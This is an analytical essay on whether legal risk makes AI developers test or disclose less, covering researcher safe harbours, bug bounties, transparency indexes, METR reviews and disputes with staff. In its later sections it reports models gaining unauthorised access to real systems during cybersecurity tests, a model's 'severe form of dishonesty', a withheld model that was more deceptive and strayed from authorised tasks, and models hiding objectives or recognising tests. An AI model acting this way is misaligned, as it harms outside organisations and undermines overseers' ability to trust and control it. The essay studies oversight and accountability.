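Most outside researchers have no contract with the developer and test the public version of a model. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work. Terms written to deter criminals also barred researchers from trying jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing images.

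A researcher who loses an account can't use it for other work either, so the threat of losing access affects what people choose to study. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers may pick milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Much of the research focused on Meta's Llama models, which people could download and test without an account, and on OpenAI's models, partly because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Failures in other companies' models were therefore more likely to go unnoticed.

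These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who would benefit from better access. The discussions also left out researchers the rules had deterred completely, so the observations could understate the problem.

Researchers face legal risks as well. A company could try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, or under a copyright law that bans breaking technical protections. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises:

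- A legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, report flaws promptly and keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith.
- A technical safe harbour, in which the company promises not to suspend such researchers' accounts. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal afterwards.

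These safe harbours would protect the researcher, unlike the bills that would limit a developer's liability to injured people. They would not protect anyone from criminal charges. They also would not spare the developer bad publicity, since the researcher could publish once the agreed period was over. That may explain why companies have been slow to offer them.

The proposals for reporting flaws follow a practice from computer security, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the system's owner first and allows time for a repair. Longpre and co-authors developed their recommendations further in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of developers' openness, cites both the earlier and the 2025 recommendations as a reason for its new questions about outside testing. The questions cover whether a developer offers a bug bounty (a payment for reporting a flaw), has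 a clear process for reporting flaws, and discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers.

### Which developers have adopted protections

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour beyond conventional security work to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft by Longpre and colleagues. Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a summary of their paper, concluded that none of the seven developers studied offered comprehensive protection.

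In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other businesses, launched a standard promise that any organisation can adopt (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and support researchers if someone else sues them. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no leading AI developer among the adopters and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control of their own programmes.

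Bug bounties are more common. The Future of Life Institute described these programmes as of mid-2026:

| Developer | What the programme covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks that yield harmful biological information, and security flaws | Private, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI | Biological risks in GPT-5.5, from April to June 2026 | By invitation or application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
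| Google DeepMind | AI vulnerabilities and abuse in Google products | Open to most people, who can publish after giving notice |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws | Open, with legal protection only for those who fully comply with the terms |
| xAI | Conventional security flaws, not model behaviour | Findings stay confidential until the company closes the report |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral | No public programme found | |

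A bounty can encourage research without protecting researchers in general. Someone who found that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in long conversations would have no obvious place to report it under the programmes listed for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Google's publication terms come closest to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, because the researcher decides when to publish.

Free access doesn't remove researchers' fear of suspension. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave safety researchers $1,000 or more in credits to use its models but applied its standard usage policies to them. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that few developers had adequate appeals processes for suspended accounts.

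### Legal caution or something else

Testers also face many problems unrelated to legal risk. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside evaluators now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often share a single connection that limits how many trials they can run. The head of one evaluation company said that a harder hacking test would require buying details of undisclosed software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Some models have also learned to recognise tests, so even a large test run in good faith may not reveal how they behave with real users.

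Cost is easiest to rule out as the reason for limited testing when two tests cost the same per trial but carry different legal risks. If an automated trial costs ten cents, 30,000 trials cost $3,000. A developer that ran that many to look for arithmetic errors, but only 300 to look for encouragement of self-harm, could hardly blame its budget for the difference. If clinicians had to read every self-harm conversation at $20 each, reviewing 30,000 of them would cost $600,000, and the budget would be a believable explanation.

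Tests skipped out of haste should follow a different pattern. A team that skips a test to meet a release date can run it a month later, while the model is still in use. If nobody ever does, lack of time is probably not the main reason. Similarly, if a team skips a test because the available methods are weak, it should be more willing to run the test once a better method exists. For example, an employer that says it can't measure bias without demographic data could be offered a way for applicants to give that data to an independent auditor. If the employer refused, its reasons would help show whether missing data was the main obstacle.

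Fear of lawsuits is harder to separate from fear of embarrassment. Singh and colleagues cite cases from conventional security testing where organisations took certain machines offline before a test to avoid an embarrassing failure. They warn that a duty to publish results could similarly lead AI companies to run fewer or easier tests. But fear of embarrassment can also encourage testing. One practitioner said that developers invest in red teaming before a release because they don't want the public to find faults in the first week.

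Fear of publicity explains non-disclosure agreements better than fear of evidence does, because a private contract doesn't stop a court from ordering a tester to testify. The agreements can still reduce legal risk, since people can't sue over a failure they have never heard of. Companies also use these agreements to protect trade secrets and to keep dangerous instructions from spreading. Stanford HAI attributes the restrictions on outside researchers to a "fear of exposing flaws", but the terms of service alone don't prove that motive.

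The strongest sign of legal caution would be failures that testers found but never wrote up. A short internal memo takes minutes to write, requires no new method, and normally becomes public only through a leak or a lawsuit. An auditor with access to the test logs could check what share of the tests that found failures led to a written report. If that share was much lower for subjects that had attracted lawsuits than for equally serious failures on other subjects, cost and haste would be poor explanations for the difference.

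## Whether AI developers have tested or disclosed less as lawsuits have grown

Few outsiders get enough access to compare an AI developer's test logs with its written reports. The available evidence comes from lawsuits, what developers publish and disputes with their own staff.

### Executives' warnings in a lawsuit

Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November 2026 to block their development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* bases much of its case on the companies' own statements. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly and a Google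 DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems.

The plaintiffs got these statements without discovery, as VandeHei and Allen had predicted. But the plaintiffs are seeking a court order, not damages, so the companies do not face punitive damages in this case. In an ordinary injury suit, a forecast about the end of the world would be weak evidence of how a particular chatbot treats a distressed user, and a test result would be much stronger evidence. A company lawyer worried by this complaint would therefore have good reason to edit the chief executive's speeches but little reason to cancel a test.

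The complaint also cites reports that developers were investigating thousands of incidents in which their models may have acted outside human control. A developer that searches its old records for failures can therefore give plaintiffs material for a complaint before it finishes the search.

Some of the quoted material comes from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also says its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how far they behave as intended) "may decline as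 a result". The complaint cites the insurance warning from an amended version that Anthropic filed two days before the groups sued.

Anthropic had a legal reason to publish these warnings, because investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out an important risk. The sentence about measuring alignment helps protect Anthropic against shareholder lawsuits, but it could also help an injured person prove that the company knew its tests might miss something. A careful lawyer might therefore admit each danger only in general terms. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Anthropic could have chosen the same wording to reassure investors rather than to limit its liability.

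### Test results in the chatbot suits

Plaintiffs in the chatbot suits rely on more specific evidence. Megan Garcia sued both Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and Google, where the chatbot's creators used to work. Her complaint alleged that Google had considered the underlying technology too dangerous to release. The judge let her pursue a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing, and that claim depended on what Google knew. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle, so a jury is unlikely to decide what Google's staff had found.

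The Raine family's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on monitoring records. The family alleges that OpenAI's automated filters flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm content, but that nobody intervened.

The other is a test result for GPT-4o, the model Raine used. When OpenAI tested it with single questions, it handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time. When OpenAI later tested it with conversations of several turns, its score fell to 73.5%. Like the invented chatbot, GPT-4o looked safe until someone tried longer conversations. OpenAI published the lower score when it launched a newer model, GPT-5, in August 2025. Raine's family quoted that score when they sued less than three weeks later.

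If OpenAI had never run the second test, the family could still have argued that testing with single questions was inadequate, but they would have had no figure to show how much the first test had missed. A lawyer could conclude that a company should not retest an old model with a better method, or at least should not publish the result, while an engineer could conclude that the company should use the better method before release.

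OpenAI published more about suicide risk among ChatGPT users after the Raines sued. Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, it estimated that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests.

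OpenAI's figures are the closest thing to a comparison of one developer's testing before and after a lawsuit on the same subject, and they show more testing afterward. But OpenAI chose what to release, and the main result was an improvement, which supports its plea of "thorough testing". The figures do not show whether lawyers stopped any other study.

The Raine suit was one of several. In spring 2026, OpenAI, Google and Character.AI faced "a stack of" consumer safety and wrongful death suits involving both children and adults, according to Futurism's *Bells Tolling*. These suits give developers a reason to test how their chatbots treat vulnerable users, but also to worry about what the tests might find.

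### Predictions after the Meta verdicts

After juries found against Meta in March 2026, Vanian (2026) wrote in the CNBC article *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that AI companies must now ask whether to keep funding research on AI's effects on users "or to suppress it". Vanian reported that Meta began clamping down on its research teams after the Haugen leak, while OpenAI and Anthropic went on to invest heavily in such research. The article did not identify a company that had chosen to suppress research.

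Eberly's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* also cites researchers who told CNBC that AI companies may focus on technical questions about their models and give less attention to how the products affect people, particularly children. A developer could publish hundreds of pages on whether its model deceives testers without studying whether teenagers who use it sleep less or see fewer friends. The research that hurt Meta was mostly about effects on users.

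Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) reported the opposite expectation, that companies would reassess their platforms and make sure they understood them. It particularly emphasized features such as age verification, which a company can add without studying its users further.

Both articles appeared within a week of the verdicts, too early for either prediction to have come true. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, points out that large penalties take years to arrive. Many details of the privacy scandal behind Meta's $25 billion penalty had emerged nearly ten years earlier. If AI companies respond mainly to final judgments against their own industry, any retreat from testing or disclosure may have barely begun.

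### Falling transparency scores

Developers' average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, while lawsuits over chatbots were growing. The 18-point fall overstates how much disclosure declined, because the 2025 edition used different and often harder questions and covered a different group of companies.

Developers were least open about training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release. Information about use matters for finding harm, but it is only part of the openness score. A company that publishes every failed safety test can still lose points for hiding the size of its training data.

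Developers also give reasons other than lawsuits for withholding information. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records Anthropic's answers for the 2025 index. Anthropic scored on only three of the first 18 questions, all of them about training data. For 11 of the 18, it said it withheld information to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property".

Legal risk could still explain some of this lack of disclosure. Copyright claims over training data remain unsettled, as Olson notes, and an author can more easily sue a developer that lists the books it copied. But even if lawsuits have led developers to disclose less about their training data, that is poor evidence about whether they test their models' outputs.

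### What METR could see and the public could not

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. These reviews show in unusual detail what a developer shares with outsiders and what it keeps from the public.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. METR researchers reviewed the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

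The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing its comments, the reviewers made only minor changes and kept their conclusions. The public therefore learned that the missing examples mattered, but not what they were. Anthropic said it had withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and future models' training data. This reason is believable because a model that had read about a gap could exploit it.

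Withholding the examples also does little to protect Anthropic in a lawsuit. Plaintiffs could request the internal version in discovery, and Anthropic would struggle to call it confidential legal advice after sharing it with METR. A company that mainly wanted to avoid damaging records would be unlikely to write the examples down and give them to outside reviewers.

Anthropic kept more from the public in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Competition is a better explanation for the redactions than liability, since details of how Anthropic trains models faster would be more useful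 to OpenAI than to an injured user's family in a lawsuit.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so redactions are easier to detect than a cancelled test. The terms have also improved since METR agreed to the August review. According to a Japanese article by Akinai (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over what they publish about risk.

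### Researchers who lost their jobs

AP reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

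Both sides describe the dispute as being about confidentiality and the company's priorities, not about keeping evidence from plaintiffs. It could still affect testing, because employees who see a colleague lose a job after sharing information with an evaluator may share less themselves, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Finding out whether that has happened would require knowing what the remaining staff now tell evaluators.

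Former xAI engineer Devin Kim made a more direct allegation about testing when he sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim says that Elon Musk expected xAI to do appropriate safety testing, but that co-founder Jimmy Ba ignored that expectation and rejected proposed safeguards for its chatbot, Grok. Ba allegedly fired Kim in September 2025, shortly before a planned presentation on AI safety to the company's leaders. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

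If the allegation is true, the dismissal kept a safety warning from people whose knowledge could matter for punitive damages. But the suit, as reported, does not accuse Ba of trying to keep them ignorant for that reason. By its account, Kim warned the company that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, treating legal risk as a reason for more testing, and the manager resisted anyway. The emphasis on unlawful acts may also partly reflect California law, which protects employees who report suspected legal violations better than those who complain that a product is unsafe.

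### Failures that developers reported themselves

Despite these signs of retreat, Anthropic has published more about its models' dangers as lawsuits have increased. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

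Anthropic published a broader report in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published its original review alongside the updated one so readers could see what had changed. By contrast, a court had to order Meta's lawyers to hand over earlier versions of research documents.

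Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists ways its assessment could be wrong. For instance, the company's models might have more hidden abilities than it believes, or recognise tests more often. The report raised the estimated misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also disclosed that for eleven months a safeguard against biological weapons had not covered a large number of contractors' conversations.

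Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose, unless it had left out the worst. That exception matters because a company can seem candid by admitting several medium-sized failures while keeping back a larger one, and a reader cannot tell. METR had access to the internal version, which gives some protection against this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds.

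Google, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, allowed an outside assessment when they took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. Meta took part even though its own research was about to be used against it in two trials. But those trials were about teenagers, so Meta could have become more cautious about research on teenagers without becoming more cautious about assessments of AI agents.

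The incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 carried more legal risk, because the companies and people affected could sue. In four cybersecurity tests, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

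Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. It didn't discover until August, while assembling material for METR, that the search had missed some transcripts. Searching those revealed a fourth incident, which dated from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no further incidents as serious. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

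Anthropic widened its search from 141,000 transcripts to 481 million, which a company trying to avoid actual knowledge would not have done. Outside review also helped, since Anthropic might never have noticed the fourth incident if METR had not asked for the transcripts. However, the wider search looked for signs of internet access, so it was not designed to find cases of a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

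In another case, Anthropic had little choice about disclosure because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had exceeded the limits of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic could have said nothing more, but it published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reported that the model's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic also described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty", a phrase that a plaintiff's lawyer could quote against the company.

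Anthropic's letter to Congress was less frank about the earlier incidents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the company described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this wording, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the letter better. The letter is evidence of favourable framing, which is common in corporate writing, and nothing in Calvin's complaint suggests that lawyers asked for that framing.

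Some of these publications are partly required. State laws on frontier models now require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and Anthropic has promised risk reports in its safety policy. But neither obligation explains why Anthropic repeated the transcript search on a much larger scale or let METR publish criticism it could have vetoed.

### The model that OpenAI held back

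In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model a few weeks before its planned release. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

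In the worked example, a developer that would have to withdraw a failed model tested only if the model was worth less than $10 million. OpenAI's behaviour does not fit this, so it must have had reasons to test besides the damages it expected to pay, such as keeping customers, satisfying its own staff or avoiding a public failure. It also lost less than the example assumes, because it replaced the model within a couple of months.

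Fear of liability might have helped stop the release, because once the test results existed, releasing the model would have exposed OpenAI to the claim that it had knowingly disregarded a danger. If so, a damaging record made the public safer because the company had already run the test. OpenAI has not indicated whether fear of liability influenced its decision.

By announcing the reason, OpenAI also set a standard that others can hold it to. If a later model harms someone through similar deception, the plaintiff can ask how that model scored on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

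### Reasons other than lawsuits

No public source shows that an AI developer dropped a test for legal reasons. The closest documented case is Meta's research on teenagers, where lawyers discussed blocking or redesigning studies, but that research was about social media.

In the best-known allegation that a developer cut AI testing short, the Raine family says OpenAI reduced its safety evaluation of GPT-4o to one week so it could launch the model a day before Google presented its own new models. If that is right, OpenAI cut testing to compete with Google and accepted a legal risk by doing so, rather than cutting it to avoid legal risk.

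Competition also explains Anthropic's redactions and many of its answers to the transparency index. Companies have an interest in giving this reason, because it sounds better than saying that victims might sue. But it is more convincing for methods that rivals could copy than for failure rates. A rival would gain little commercially from learning that a chatbot mishandles 3% of long conversations, so a developer that called such a figure a trade secret would deserve more suspicion.

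Security is a good reason to withhold the details of a weakness, at least until engineers have fixed it. It does not explain why a company would withhold how many weaknesses it found or when it found them, or why it would decide not to test for them.

Cost is now a weaker excuse for leaving records unread. In Anthropic's transcript search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts, far more than any team of people could have read in the time. But expert judgement and studies that follow real users for months are still expensive. If developers neglect research on users, as the researchers who spoke to CNBC fear, cost is a plausible reason, alongside the lesson of Meta's trials.

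The published evidence is also biased in a way that reading more of it won't correct. Anthropic accounts for most of it, and a company that invites evaluators into its offices is unlikely to cancel tests on legal advice. Developers that publish little may be doing so out of legal caution, or because they haven't done the testing.

### Comparisons that could settle the matter

Comparing subjects and companies would help explain a fall in Meta's research, and the same comparisons would work for AI testing. In the following invented example, each developer counts the trials it ran in the year before and the year after the first lawsuit against any of them over a chatbot's responses to distressed users.

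| Developer | Trials with simulated users in distress | Trials for coding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sued | 40,000, then 24,000 (down 40%) | 40,000, then 36,000 (down 10%) |
| Not sued | 30,000, then 27,000 (down 10%) | 30,000, then 27,000 (down 10%) |

Neither a general budget cut nor an industry-wide change in testing methods explains the extra fall of 30 percentage points in distress trials at the sued developer. A budget cut would have reduced its coding trials as much as its distress trials, and a change in methods would have affected both companies. Counting trials is more reliable than counting tests, because a team can merge three tests into one without testing any less.

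A drop in testing after a lawsuit could also be a response to bad publicity, since lawsuits make headlines. Confidential claims would help separate the effect of publicity from that of legal risk. Some disputes begin with a private letter from a lawyer, or go to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the court. If a developer ran fewer tests soon after a claim that no journalist had heard about, publicity would be a poor explanation.

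OpenAI added to its tests after the Raine suit, so the comparison might show that testing has increased. If it does, it would be important to check which kinds of tests were added, because a developer could add thousands of short conversations, which its chatbot already handles well, while running fewer long ones.

As with Meta's studies, records of proposed and cancelled tests would be even more useful than records of completed ones. If the Raine case goes far enough for the family to make messages about the release schedule public, those messages could show why OpenAI's evaluation took one week.

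METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to see some cancelled tests. They are less likely to see the legal advice behind a cancellation, because a company that shows such advice to outsiders risks losing legal privilege over it. They could still ask the researchers who proposed the tests what reason they were given for the cancellation.

Comparing several developers would be harder. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could check, and that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. One company's 40,000 trials may be much less demanding than another's 4,000. An evaluator could reduce this problem by having every developer run the same set of conversations before each release, and keeping some of them secret so that nobody could train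 a model to pass.
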